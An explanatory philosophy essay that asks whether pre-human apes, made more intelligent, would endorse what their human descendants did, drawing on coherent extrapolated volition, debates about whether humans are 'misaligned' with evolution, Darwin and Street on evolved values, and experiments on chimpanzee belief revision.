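# Would our pre-human ancestors, made more intelligent, endorse what their descendants did?

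## The question and where it came from

Suppose someone could take one of the extinct apes from which humans descend, leave what it cares about unchanged, and make it intelligent enough to understand what its distant descendants became and did. Would it approve? The question belongs to both ethics and metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. A natural answer is that the ape would probably favour more capable descendants, but that whether it would also approve of what they did with that capability is much harder to say and may have no answer.

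A newcomer to an internet forum about AI risk raised a version of this question, asking whether apes, if they had controlled human evolution, should have allowed it or stopped it. The newcomer reasoned that apes would probably be better off without humans, so from their point of view they should probably have stopped it. Most humans, however, are glad it happened. The newcomer also suggested that human evolution might have been good from a wider standpoint, such as that of the Earth or the universe, even though the apes lost by it. The newcomer asked because humans may now be in the apes' position with respect to AI, and wondered whether people who assess the risks consider any interests but human ones.

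One answer was that the question has no meaning until someone says whose values should settle it. On this view, nothing is good or bad from the standpoint of the Earth, because the Earth has no standpoint. Another commenter made the same point by describing the Earth as a large ball of lifeless rock. Many philosophers would reject this metaethical claim, such as those who think suffering is bad regardless of what anyone cares about. But they can still ask what an ape would approve of, because that question is about the ape's values and makes sense whether or not there is some further fact about what is good.

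A related answer is that human evolution was good by human values and perhaps bad by ape values. A commenter objected that humans are still apes, and that as long as they survive, they are a good outcome by their ancestors' values. The commenter added that the animals with reason to complain are the cousins that humans outcompeted.

The most careful answer came from a commenter who supposed that pre-human apes had somehow become intelligent enough to understand the question. The commenter thought they would probably have endorsed the development of human intelligence in their remote descendants, since almost any extension of their values would include more capable descendants. The commenter was much less sure whether they would have endorsed what those descendants did with that intelligence, and doubted that the question was even meaningful, because the answer would depend entirely on which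 values and ways of reasoning "enough intelligence" was assumed to include.

### Which apes

The newcomer's argument contains a common mistake. The apes that would be better off without humans are those alive now, such as chimpanzees and gorillas, and humans did not descend from them. The anthropologist Zach Cofran writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *Re-thinking evolution* (2022) that humans did not evolve from any animal alive today. Living apes are humans' closest living relatives, not preserved ancestors, and, as Cofran adds in Discover Magazine's *If humans evolved from apes why do apes still exist*, all of these animals are still evolving.

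Better-known versions of the comparison also make the slip of treating chimpanzees as our ancestors. In the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." This is his shorthand for the argument that advanced AI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is frightening. Carlsmith says the argument is far from airtight and offers it as a prompt for intuition. For that purpose, it hardly matters that humans did not descend from chimpanzees. It matters a good deal for endorsement, because a pre-human ape looking at human history would be judging its own descendants rather than a rival species.

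An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) does start from ancestors. The writer says that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage, and so to a species whose evolution meant their own marginalisation. But humans marginalised gorillas, not those ancestors, which had disappeared millions of years before humans existed. The writer connects the two by assuming that gorillas stayed at the biological and technological level of the shared ancestors. The biological part of that assumption conflicts with Cofran's point about continuing evolution.

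So there are three groups of animals to keep apart:

- Pre-human apes are the extinct apes from which humans descend.
- Their other descendants and relatives include today's chimpanzees and gorillas, along with extinct side branches such as *Paranthropus*, a genus of heavy-jawed apes that walked upright.
- Unrelated species are all the rest. (Strictly speaking nothing alive is unrelated to humans, since whales, earthworms and bacteria share ancestors with them too. The word here just means any species outside the ape family.)

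Which species count as descendants, and which only as relatives, depends on which ancestor one picks. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago. An ape that lived ten million years ago, before gorillas branched off, may have humans, chimpanzees and gorillas among its descendants, and it would then have to judge what humans did to the other two. An ape that lived four million years ago on the human side of the split has neither chimpanzees nor gorillas as descendants, so their losses may not matter to it if it cares only about its own line.

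The answer probably differs between the groups, too. The commenter who thought pre-human apes would endorse human intelligence also thought that animals outside human ancestry would very likely have endorsed none of it, given what is now happening to most of their descendants. For most other species, the rise of human intelligence has meant mass extinction. A favourable answer is plausible only for the pre-human apes, and an argument based on chimpanzees' complaints doesn't weaken it.

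### Capability and what came of it

The careful reply also separates two things that an ape might endorse. One is capability growth, meaning the descendants' gain in intelligence and in power to achieve their aims, apart from what they use it for. The other is outcomes, meaning what the descendants did with that capability and what resulted. People often approve of one without the other. A mother may be delighted that her son learned chemistry and appalled by what he uses it to make. Her reactions are consistent, whether or not she wishes he had never learned it.

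The newcomer asked whether the apes should have allowed human evolution. An ape with a veto would have had to accept or refuse all of it, including whatever came of it. If asked for its opinion afterwards, the ape could judge each part separately and say that it likes the intelligence and the medicine but hates the rest.

Endorsement here means approval on reflection. An ape that merely predicted human history, tolerated it or benefited from it would not thereby have endorsed it. One commenter held that humans are a good outcome by their ancestors' standards so long as humans survive. That is right if a pre-human ape cared only about continuing its line, since it now has eight billion living descendants. If it also cared about other things, such as the company of its group or a particular way of living, survival counts in favour of the outcome but does not settle the question. The newcomer's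 opposing argument, that apes would be better off without humans, is about their welfare, and it would take a further argument to show what they would approve of on reflection.

### Adding to a mind

No ape that lived six million years ago had an opinion about human history. To get a verdict one has to extrapolate, which means working out what a creature would want if it knew more, reasoned better or understood itself better. People do this constantly on a small scale. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, has the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. There is no orange juice, but there is lemonade. You suppose that your friend would want the lemonade if they knew what you know about the refrigerator, so you bring that. What you did was take your model of the friend's mind, correct one belief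 in it, leave the wants alone, and read off what the corrected friend would choose. (The subject of the entry, coherent extrapolated volition or CEV, is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and reasoned better.)

The lemonade case is easy because your friend is missing only one fact, and you can go back and ask if in doubt. The ape lacks nearly everything it would need to judge its descendants, and nobody can check the answer with it. It presumably has no concept of a species, or of descendants several hundred thousand generations away, and so no settled attitude to either. Whoever runs the thought experiment has to decide what to add to the ape's mind, in what order, and when to stop. A procedure is one full set of those decisions. The ape's starting values are what it cared about before anyone added anything, and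 the extrapolated ape is the hypothetical creature that results, whose verdict we want.

The satire *A Thinking Ape's Critique of Trans-Simianism* shows why this question is delicate. Its narrator is an ape who mocks a colleague, Klomp, for predicting a "post-simian" world that includes writing. The narrator objects that writing is impossible because words are sounds, not pictures, and that even if it were possible, he would rather keep his memories in his head than on a piece of bark. The first objection is a factual mistake that more knowledge would correct, but the second is harder to classify. Perhaps he would drop it once he had used a library, or perhaps he values carrying his past around with him and would still do so however much he learned. Extrapolation ought to correct his mistakes and keep his values, and it isn't obvious which of these his objection to bark is.

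*A short story about differing intelligence levels* describes a version of the experiment. In the year 300,000 BC, visiting aliens give a group of chimpanzees a drug that makes them brilliant and leave them a bioengineering machine. The drug doesn't change their genes, so the effect lasts only one generation. The chimpanzees are cousins of humans, not ancestors, and the machine lets them act, whereas the extrapolated ape can only judge. But people who talk about making an ape more intelligent tend to imagine something like this drug, which adds thinking power as if it were a single substance and changes nothing else in the mind. It is doubtful that any real addition to a mind could work that way, and the ape's verdict on what its descendants did may depend on whether it could.

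### Three meanings of "coherently"

One way to express the doubt about outcomes is to ask whether pre-human apes would *coherently* endorse them. "Coherently" can mean at least three things here, and an ape's judgment could be coherent in one sense but not in another.

It can mean that the question is well defined. "Was human evolution good for the Earth?" is not well defined if the Earth has no values to consult. The question about the ape is closer to being well defined, since the ape did care about things, but it remains incomplete until someone specifies a procedure for answering it. If equally acceptable procedures give different verdicts, asking what the ape would say is like asking how long a journey takes without saying whether one is walking or driving. A verdict is determinate if every acceptable procedure gives it. The commenter in effect suspected that there is a determinate verdict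 about capability growth but none about outcomes.

"Coherently" can also mean that the verdict is free of contradiction. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Psychologists have produced such circular preferences in many experiments, and there is no reason to think apes are immune. An extrapolated ape might prefer a history with small bands of clever descendants to one with no clever descendants, a history with cities to one with small bands, and a history with no clever descendants to one with cities. Each comparison has a definite answer, but because the preferences are circular, they don't yield a verdict on human history.

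To help a person whose tastes in three toppings are circular, one can have them choose among all three at once, find out which they enjoy most, or leave them to it. One can also explain the circle to them and see what they ask for then. The entry warns that their answer may vary wildly with how the problem is explained, in which case one should use one of the other remedies. This warning is serious for the ape because explaining the circle is itself a step in the extrapolation, so resolving a contradictory verdict this way can leave the question ill defined.

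Finally, "coherent" can mean that the members of the species agree, as it does in the name of CEV. Nearly all humans, once extrapolated, might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. Yudkowsky's original idea was that an AI should act only where people agree. If they agreed on nothing, not even the paperclips, one should suspect that one had extrapolated them in a silly way. That is sensible advice for someone who has to act, but nobody has to act on what a long-dead ape would have thought. There is therefore less pressure to find agreement among the apes, and "they would have been divided" is a good result.

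Pre-human apes might well have been divided. They could agree that their young should live and eat, but disagree about whether farming was worth it. Whether they would still count as agreeing overall depends on how one weighs their preferences. In CEV, a few people with a strong preference can outweigh many with a weak one, so a handful of extrapolated apes horrified by the outcomes might prevail over many more who mildly approved. Nobody has specified a rule for apes that would decide which group prevails.

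## Whose values are extrapolated, and what they were

We need to define the apes' values before we can weigh the horrified apes against the mildly approving ones. "The species' values" could mean what individual apes wanted, some combination of what all of them wanted, or the reproductive success that natural selection shaped them for.

It is natural to start with the values of individuals, because individuals have wants, but the answer might then depend on which ape one picks. A dominant male and a low-ranking mother presumably wanted different things from their group, and those differences might remain even after both understood human history.

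The apes' wants are hard to combine because many of them are about the ape who has them. If every mother wants her own infant to eat first, this could count as complete agreement, because they all want the same thing for their own infants, or as complete conflict, because no two of them want the same infant to eat first. Keeping only the outcomes that every ape wants would exclude this wish and the wish for high rank, though both were probably among the apes' strongest. Adding up all the wants instead would favor plentiful food, since it gives every mother most of what she wants, while the wishes for rank would roughly cancel out because only one ape can be on top.

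Reproductive success is a different kind of candidate because no ape ever wanted it. Biologists measure it as inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the genes an individual passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Apes had no concept of a gene. They ate because they were hungry and carried their infants because they were attached to them. Reproductive success isn't a goal of natural selection either, since selection is just the process by which some variants leave more copies than others. Learning where a want came from doesn't by itself produce a new one, so an ape clever enough to work out why its drives evolved wouldn't necessarily adopt reproductive success as its goal. Plenty of people understand why selection favoured parental love, and they don't love an adopted child any less for it.

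### Are humans a success by evolution's standard?

People debate this question mostly because they want a precedent for AI. Evolution produced a general intelligence, so if that intelligence ended up pursuing something other than what evolution selected for, the same might happen with AI. The dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares making this argument. Soares says that selecting apes for fitness didn't produce humans who aim at fitness. Humans can reason about fitness, which the apes couldn't, yet they invented condoms, which prevent pregnancy.

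Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that what matters is how well humans score by evolution's standard, which he takes to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. He also argues that if intelligence tended to break the link with reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and nobody has found any. In the dialogue he puts the point more formally. Let E(W) be how well a state of the world W scores on fitness, and B(W) how well it scores on whatever human brains optimize for. Brains have long pushed the world towards high B, and E has become enormous too, so any gap between E and B can't have lowered E much so far.

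TekhneMakre, a critic of Cannell, thinks Cannell is counting the wrong thing. Selection within a species promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total falls. If a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less, it will spread to every member and may drive the species extinct. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear. By this relative measure, most people are obviously not trying very hard to spread their genes, since few men are keen to donate sperm and many couples who could raise children avoid having them.

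Another commenter objected that a gene would be a perfect success on this measure if it cut a population from a million to ten and all ten survivors carried it. Cannell points out that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failures tell us little about the species. The critic eventually concluded instead that evolution doesn't have a utility function (a ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to move up), so humans can't be misaligned with it.

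Kaj Sotala reaches a similar conclusion in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, using an example about breeding moths. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them, carrying 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 of a variant for dark wings. He lets all the palest moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The next generation has 5,400 copies of the pale variant and 2,600 of the dark one, so their fitnesses, measured as new copies per original copy, are 45 and 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths. But he was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say he was selecting for fitness. In the wild, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot from English factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale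 ones.

If Cannell's count were also the ape's standard, the ape would approve of human history no matter how its descendants lived. A commenter on his post suggested measuring success by total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans, because humans breed them for food. By that standard, the wild ancestors of cattle should approve of the beef industry. This isn't an objection to Cannell, who makes no claim about what anyone would approve of. The critic's relative measure can't be used to judge the species as a whole, because the shares of rival genes always add up to one, so any ape line's gain is another's loss.

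Soares's observation applies to the apes as well as to humans. An ape that never cared about fitness has no reason to object to condoms for reducing it, though it might be upset by its children's childlessness if it wanted grandchildren around.

Sotala's view is the most useful here, because the traits that selection favoured include plausible starting values for the extrapolation, such as sexual desire, jealousy and attachment to the young. He thinks humans mostly still act on these. People limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect, and foragers have had smaller families than farmers. If he's right, an extrapolated ape would recognise many of its own motives in its descendants. It might still deplore what they did, just as a jealous person can deplore what someone else did out of jealousy.

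### What living apes want

The evidence about particular wants comes mostly from chimpanzees. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) suggests that chimpanzees have a primitive, wordless experience of some actions as "called for", including actions that keep them alive or help their offspring. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping a chimpanzee that has shared food with them, groomed them or supported their position in the hierarchy. Street thinks this is plausible but says it needs to be stated more precisely and properly tested.

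Harnden-Warwick (1997), in *Psychological Realism, Morality, and Chimpanzees*, goes further and finds the elements of a morality in chimpanzee behaviour. Chimpanzees keep track of favours, react aggressively to individuals who don't return them, and console others in distress. Adults also tolerate behaviour from infants that they would not accept from older animals, which suggests they distinguish those who know the rules from those who don't. His most striking case comes from a colony at Arnhem, where a fight among three males left one of them, Luit, dead. Afterwards Puist, a high-ranking female and a close ally of Luit's, attacked one of the other two by herself. Harnden-Warwick interprets this as revenge, because the attack was too risky to make sense as a political move. He may be right, but this is one incident, and an ally might have attacked out of anger alone. The review *Old and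 New Approaches to Animal Cognition* offers some less anecdotal support for an interest in punishment, reporting that chimpanzees will make sacrifices to watch antisocial individuals being punished.

It's much less clear that any of this concern reaches outsiders. Harnden-Warwick concedes that the recorded cases of consolation and revenge are about particular individuals, and that obstacles seem to limit fellow feeling beyond a narrow circle. He doesn't think this rules out a chimpanzee morality, since Aristotle's ethics also left out slaves, foreigners and women. But this limit matters for the verdict on human history, because most of the people and animals in that history would have been strangers to any given ape.

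### How living apes reason

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested how chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda handle evidence. They hid food in one of several containers, gave the chimpanzees a clue, let them choose, and then gave them another clue and a chance to switch. Seeing the food was strong evidence and hearing something rattle was weak evidence. The chimpanzees mostly stuck with their first choice when the second clue was weaker than the first and switched when it was stronger.

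The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports two experiments in which 15 chimpanzees were much more likely to switch boxes when their first clue had been the weak one (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both p < .001). In a third experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, new evidence undermined the first clue without supporting the alternative. A chimpanzee that had chosen a box after seeing food through blurry glass might then discover a picture of an apple stuck to a screen, and one that had heard a rattle might be shown a stone. The chimpanzees switched more often after these discoveries than after similar ones that left the clue intact (χ² = 16.27, p < .001).

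Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) says that the chimps' rational choices were two or three times as common as non-rational ones, or about 67% to 75% of the total. That is well above chance, but Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* overstates their consistency when it says that they "almost always" chose the box that a model of rational choice predicted. They chose non-rationally about a quarter to a third of the time, on a task much simpler than assessing the Industrial Revolution.

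Chimpanzees also seem to realise that they might be wrong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered to swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't been able to see where the food went. But individuals may differ greatly. In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, only one of three chimpanzees, Sherman, checked containers in the pattern expected of an animal inferring where the food was.

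Evidence on how apes respond to disagreement is mixed. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues gave apes and children a choice between two boxes holding rewards of different sizes. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, the experimenters then turned the boxes to show the rewards through lenses that made them look larger or smaller. When this conflicted with their first choice, apes and five-year-olds looked in from the top to check. But when a partner pointed to the other box, children tended to check again, while chimpanzees ignored the pointing. The 2026 abstract reports a more favourable result: chimpanzees yielded more often when they had no evidence themselves and could tell that a competitor did. These results are compatible, since a competitor who has visibly looked in the box provides better evidence than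 a partner who only points. The second effect was weak, though (p = .043). If apes care little about what others think, an extrapolation that has them argue things out together would change them a lot before the arguing began.

All these experiments are about what chimpanzees believe. A chimpanzee that learns the apple is a picture goes to the other box because it still wants an apple. None of them tested whether an ape will change what it wants after thinking about its reasons.

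### From living apes to extinct ones

Chimpanzees have had as long to change since the common ancestor as humans have, so we can't assume the ancestor was like them. Researchers usually look instead for traits that humans and living apes share, and assume the ancestor had them too. Using this method in a book on the evolution of morality, the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell conclude that the common ancestor had sympathy, loyalty and some form of altruism. A highly critical reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that we can learn virtually nothing about the minds or emotions of early hominins (humans' ancestors and relatives since the split from chimpanzees) from skeletons and artifacts. The reviewer mainly criticizes the book's claims about later stages, such as the emergence of trust and respect millions of years ago, but the lack of direct evidence is a problem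 for claims about the common ancestor too.

The inference from shared traits is still reasonable, because it would be a bit of a coincidence if both lines had independently acquired the same attachment to their young. But it is biased, because it can only find traits that humans have, and so misses anything the ancestor cared about that humans have since lost. An ape reconstructed this way will seem more like us than the real one was, and so will probably seem more likely to approve of us.

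The starting values also depend on which living relative we use as a model for the ancestor. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they are considerably more tolerant of neighbouring groups, so modelling the ancestor on them would give it different values about strangers. We won't be able to tell from the fossils which model is right.

### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin's *Descent of Man* (1871) gives a reason to think that exactly what the apes cared about would matter even if they were made much more intelligent. Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably develop a conscience once its intellect approached a human's. Social instincts are always present, he says, whereas a desire such as hunger is strong for a while and then hard to recall. An animal that could remember its past actions would keep noticing that it had let a passing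 desire override a lasting social instinct, and would feel bad about it. Language would then let the group express what it expected of its members, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

On this account, an animal needs intellect to have a conscience, but its instincts determine what it feels obliged to do. Darwin therefore denied that other social animals would develop the same morality as ours. If people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. They would still have a sense of right and wrong, and could feel guilty about failing to do their duty.

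The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied in a note to a later edition that humans had often resorted to infanticide, so greater intellect might well not lead to a milder solution. His evidence was Victorian reports about peoples he called savages, and even taken at face value, these show only that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee mildness. Sidgwick could reply that those people hadn't reflected enough. The two disagree about whether reflection tends to correct an instinct like the bee's or just helps one to act on it, and the answer matters a great deal for the ape.

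Street uses the same idea to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone cares about or would care about on reflection. She asks why people see the death of their children as a horror rather than something to aim for. Creatures who saw helping a relative as a reason against an action, or who thought kindness deserved punishment, would have left few descendants. Selection favoured some tendencies long before anyone could put a moral judgement into words, and many of our judgements are reflective endorsements of those tendencies.

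Realists then have to explain how these pressures relate to the moral truths they believe in. If there's no relation, most of our moral judgements are probably mistaken, since it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have pushed us towards the truth. Realists could instead say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce, but Street thinks this is bad science, because the simpler explanation is that certain attitudes led to more offspring whether or not they were true. Realists have replies, and Street grants that rational reflection has influenced our values too. If realism is true and enough intelligence would reveal the moral facts, apes, bees and humans might all end up agreeing. If Street is right, greater intelligence would only lead each of them to a consistent version of what it already cares about.

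### Whether a wordless creature has definite values

Street distinguishes the feeling that something is called for, which a chimpanzee may have, from a full evaluative judgement, which involves language and the ability to step back and question that feeling. The pre-human ape presumably had only the feeling, and it is unclear whether that is enough to extrapolate values from.

The belief experiments suggest that apes' minds contain more than simple impulses. But Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and commented on the 2025 study for Scientific American, said it was unclear how an animal without language could represent the propositions that make up human beliefs. Perhaps chimpanzees think mostly in pictures.

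A similar problem arises for wants. Suppose an ape mother feels strongly drawn to feed her infant. She may care about her offspring as such, or about the small familiar creature she has carried for two years, or about whatever cries in a particular way. In the forest these are all the same animal, so nothing she does shows which of them she cares about. The difference matters when one asks what she would think of human history. Someone who cares about offspring as such might extend that care to remote descendants, while someone who cares about this particular infant has no obvious reason to. One could ask a person which they care about, although people are often vague about such things too. There may be no fact about which the ape cares about, in which case whoever runs the extrapolation will be choosing part of her values for her.

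### Should anyone extrapolate animals at all?

People have already debated whether CEV should include living animals. Yudkowsky's proposal would extrapolate only living humans, and Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, extrapolated humans would decide to protect animals anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, such as a wish to become god-emperors ruling over other suffering animals. Third, in fairness to people who may not agree, those who care about animals should have to spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

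The entry admits that the first two reasons alone would also justify the people running the project in leaving out the rest of humanity. The case for excluding animals therefore depends mostly on the third reason and on the fact that animals can't support the project or object to it. The entry makes a similar point about dead humans, who can't object either. Pre-human apes would be excluded on both grounds, because they were animals and are now dead.

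But these are reasons not to give animals a say over the future, and the thought experiment gives the ape no power. None of these reasons implies that animals lack wishes to extrapolate. If anything, the worry about god-emperors depends on animals having such wishes.

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for including all present and future sentient beings. He compares CEV, which extrapolates only humans, to a version that extrapolates only men. Men might turn out, on reflection, to care about women's interests as much as their own, but nobody would accept the proposal on that basis, and humans' record with farm animals gives even less reason to trust them with animals' interests. He also thinks that if fairness requires including young children and people who have never heard of AI, it is inconsistent to exclude animals, who are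 just as powerless to object. He admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but he thinks the danger from strange preferences is small, because the potential victims would also be extrapolated and would strongly oppose their own suffering. Moret doesn't claim that anyone should definitely try this in practice, since a botched attempt or a political backlash could make things worse for animals.

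He answers the problem of language by saying that any sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones, and that these wants can already be extrapolated. Animals can't reflect on their values, but humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and in both cases the added abilities are supposed to make up for it. This seems right, and it means that the pre-human ape had some starting values even if it had no words for them. But those values may not be enough to determine whether it would endorse what its descendants did, because an ape's wish to avoid its own pain leaves open what it would think about anyone else's.

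## What it means to extrapolate values to greater intelligence

Even an ape without words wants to avoid its own pain, so extrapolation has a starting point. We can write the extrapolation as E(v, p), where v is the starting values and p is the procedure. For a given v and p, E assigns a verdict of "endorse", "reject" or "no verdict" to any item, such as "some of your descendants learned to write" or "some of your descendants kept pigs in sheds".

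"No verdict" has to be a possible result, because v is probably not a complete ranking of outcomes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and operate in different contexts, so no single utility function could represent them all. If that's right, an ape's wants may not determine how a history with writing and pigsties compares to one with neither, and thinking harder won't necessarily fill the gap. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) likewise accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense, and thinks nobody should force an answer out of a procedure that can't supply one.

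Calling something a procedure for extrapolation doesn't make it one. Yudkowsky imagines replacing a man with a potted plant and reading his wishes from the waving of its leaves. A rough test is to change v and see whether the verdicts change. If somebody makes an ape intelligent by swapping its mind for a history professor's, the verdicts will be the professor's, whether v came from an ape, a bee or a squirrel. (The test is only rough, because if moral realism is true, a perfectly good procedure could bring all three to the same verdicts.)

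### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's main example, a man called Fred chooses between box A and box B, one of which holds a diamond he wants. He asks for box A, guessing that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred still wants box B in a sense that Yudkowsky calls "volition", because he wanted the box with the diamond, would have picked B if he had known, and will be disappointed when he opens A. The informed Fred is so similar to the real one that people skip the extrapolation and just say that Fred wants box B.

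Yudkowsky then asks Fred how to write the code of an AI that would be good for humanity, which is a much harder question. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need to learn new facts, skills and several whole disciplines, and to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Even a crash course would take years. Versions of Fred whose lives had gone slightly differently would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. But some of his present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

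The pre-human ape's position is a more extreme version of the hunter-gatherer's. The ape has no idea what a city is, but it presumably wouldn't want one in which its own young starved. That follows almost entirely from v. Its verdict on real cities, where most infants live and most people are strangers to one another, depends much more on p.

### The clauses of CEV, applied to an ape

Yudkowsky describes his procedure in a string of short clauses. He wrote them for humans, and some of them fit an ape badly.

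The clause "knew more" covers Fred and his diamond. The chimpanzees in Uganda were already doing something like this when they switched containers after getting a better clue. But while Fred can learn which box holds the diamond without any other change to his mind, an ape's mind would have to be expanded before it could learn that some of its descendants invented vaccination, because it would first need the ideas of a disease and of a remote descendant. We would also have to decide what knowing involves, since the ape could learn about childhood disease as a mortality rate or by watching one infant die of measles. According to Arbital, phrases like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden even for humans.

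"Thought faster" seems to be the clause that would make an ape more intelligent. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but who, after another week's thought, would prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. He also applies the clause to thinking better, as long as the change is a straightforward extension of what the mind already does, such as running on more neurons. It's unclear how much this would help an ape judge what its descendants did. An ape mind running a thousand times faster might get many more bananas without ever thinking about its distant descendants. The clause covers adding language if language is more of something apes already have. But if language takes something apes lack altogether, whoever adds it is building a new part, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* doesn't settle how that part should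 connect to the old ones, such as whether a new ability to think about strangers should come with any concern for them.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" fits worst. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says it's because Steve hurts people, but an inspection of his mind shows that this is a rationalisation and that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to stop hating would grow stronger even after he learned that there are no such beings, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

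This works only because Fred has wants about his own wants. The experiments on living apes tested only beliefs, so they don't show that apes have such wants. When a low-ranking ape holds back from food in front of a stronger one, its fear is stronger than its hunger, but it needn't wish that it were less hungry or less afraid. So a pre-human ape may have had no wish to be a better ape. Whoever runs the extrapolation could then skip the clause, which would produce a brilliant ape that still had all its hatreds. They could wait to see whether the ape forms such a wish once it can remember its actions and compare them, as Darwin's account of conscience would predict. Or they could supply the wish themselves, but then they would be putting their own idea of a better ape into p and treating the result as the ape's verdict.

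Yudkowsky runs into the same difficulty with infants. He thinks that extrapolating a six-month-old purely from its own psychology might produce a sort of super-infant, because the idea that infants should grow into people comes from their genes and parents, not from their own minds. He would rather not do this to infants, but leaves open that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it. An ape has less to guide its extrapolation than an infant, whose parents can say what they hope it will become. The ape's parents, so far as they wanted anything for it, presumably wanted a healthy ape.

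Yudkowsky points out that letting the ape choose its own direction by making it wiser and then asking it what wisdom is would be circular, since nobody can say how they would define "flongy" if they were flongier. One can instead add knowledge and thinking time, ask the resulting creature what it counts as wisdom, move it that way and ask again. The process has to start from what he calls "the foothills of your current self". An ape's own judgement could shape the later steps of p in this way, but somebody else has to choose the early ones.

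Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because he doesn't want to extrapolate people as if each had made every decision alone. People change one another's minds, and he thinks some of those influences make them nicer, though he expects that others, such as trash-talk television, wouldn't deserve to count. An ape would also have to grow up with others. Arguments within its own group might make its members kinder, or might just make them better at forming alliances against the neighbours. If it grew up among humans, it would hear human history defended by the species whose conduct it was judging.

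Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", Fred's desires count only if he would want them to. Yudkowsky settles which desires count before working out Fred's volition. An ape has no view on which of its desires should count. We could ask the extrapolated ape instead, but by then somebody has already picked the desires to extrapolate. Humans have a milder form of this problem. Yudkowsky grants that designers have to write the first version of the procedure before it can help find a better one, but humans can at least object to that first version.

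### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also introduces three rough measures, including spread and muddle. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them. Spread is unpredictability. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or too hard to calculate. For the ape, spread would mean that running the same procedure on it many times sometimes gave "endorse" and sometimes "reject". Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. A muddled ape might disapprove of cities whenever it looked at one but miss them whenever it looked at a history without any. Enough spread or muddle would leave E with "no verdict".

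Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the creature as it is now, and how firm the steps were that led there. Yudkowsky's scale has four points:

- Ground zero is the creature's actual decision.
- At a short distance, the creature would readily agree once somebody explained.
- At a medium distance, it would take long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious.
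- At a long distance, the creature would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible", as opposed to outrageous or annoying.

Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and his wish not to kill Steve is at a medium one. A chimpanzee that has picked the wrong container is also only a short distance from picking the right one, because it just needs a clear view of the food. But a verdict on human history is at a long distance from any pre-human ape, because the ape can't take the years of lessons that might get Fred from the Islets to a view about AI.

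But one part of the definition can be met without the other. If every step from the ape to the extrapolated ape is small, and the creature at each stage would readily agree to the next, then the steps are firm, even though the original ape couldn't have understood most of them. Extrapolating in this way seems to be about the best anyone could do for an ape.

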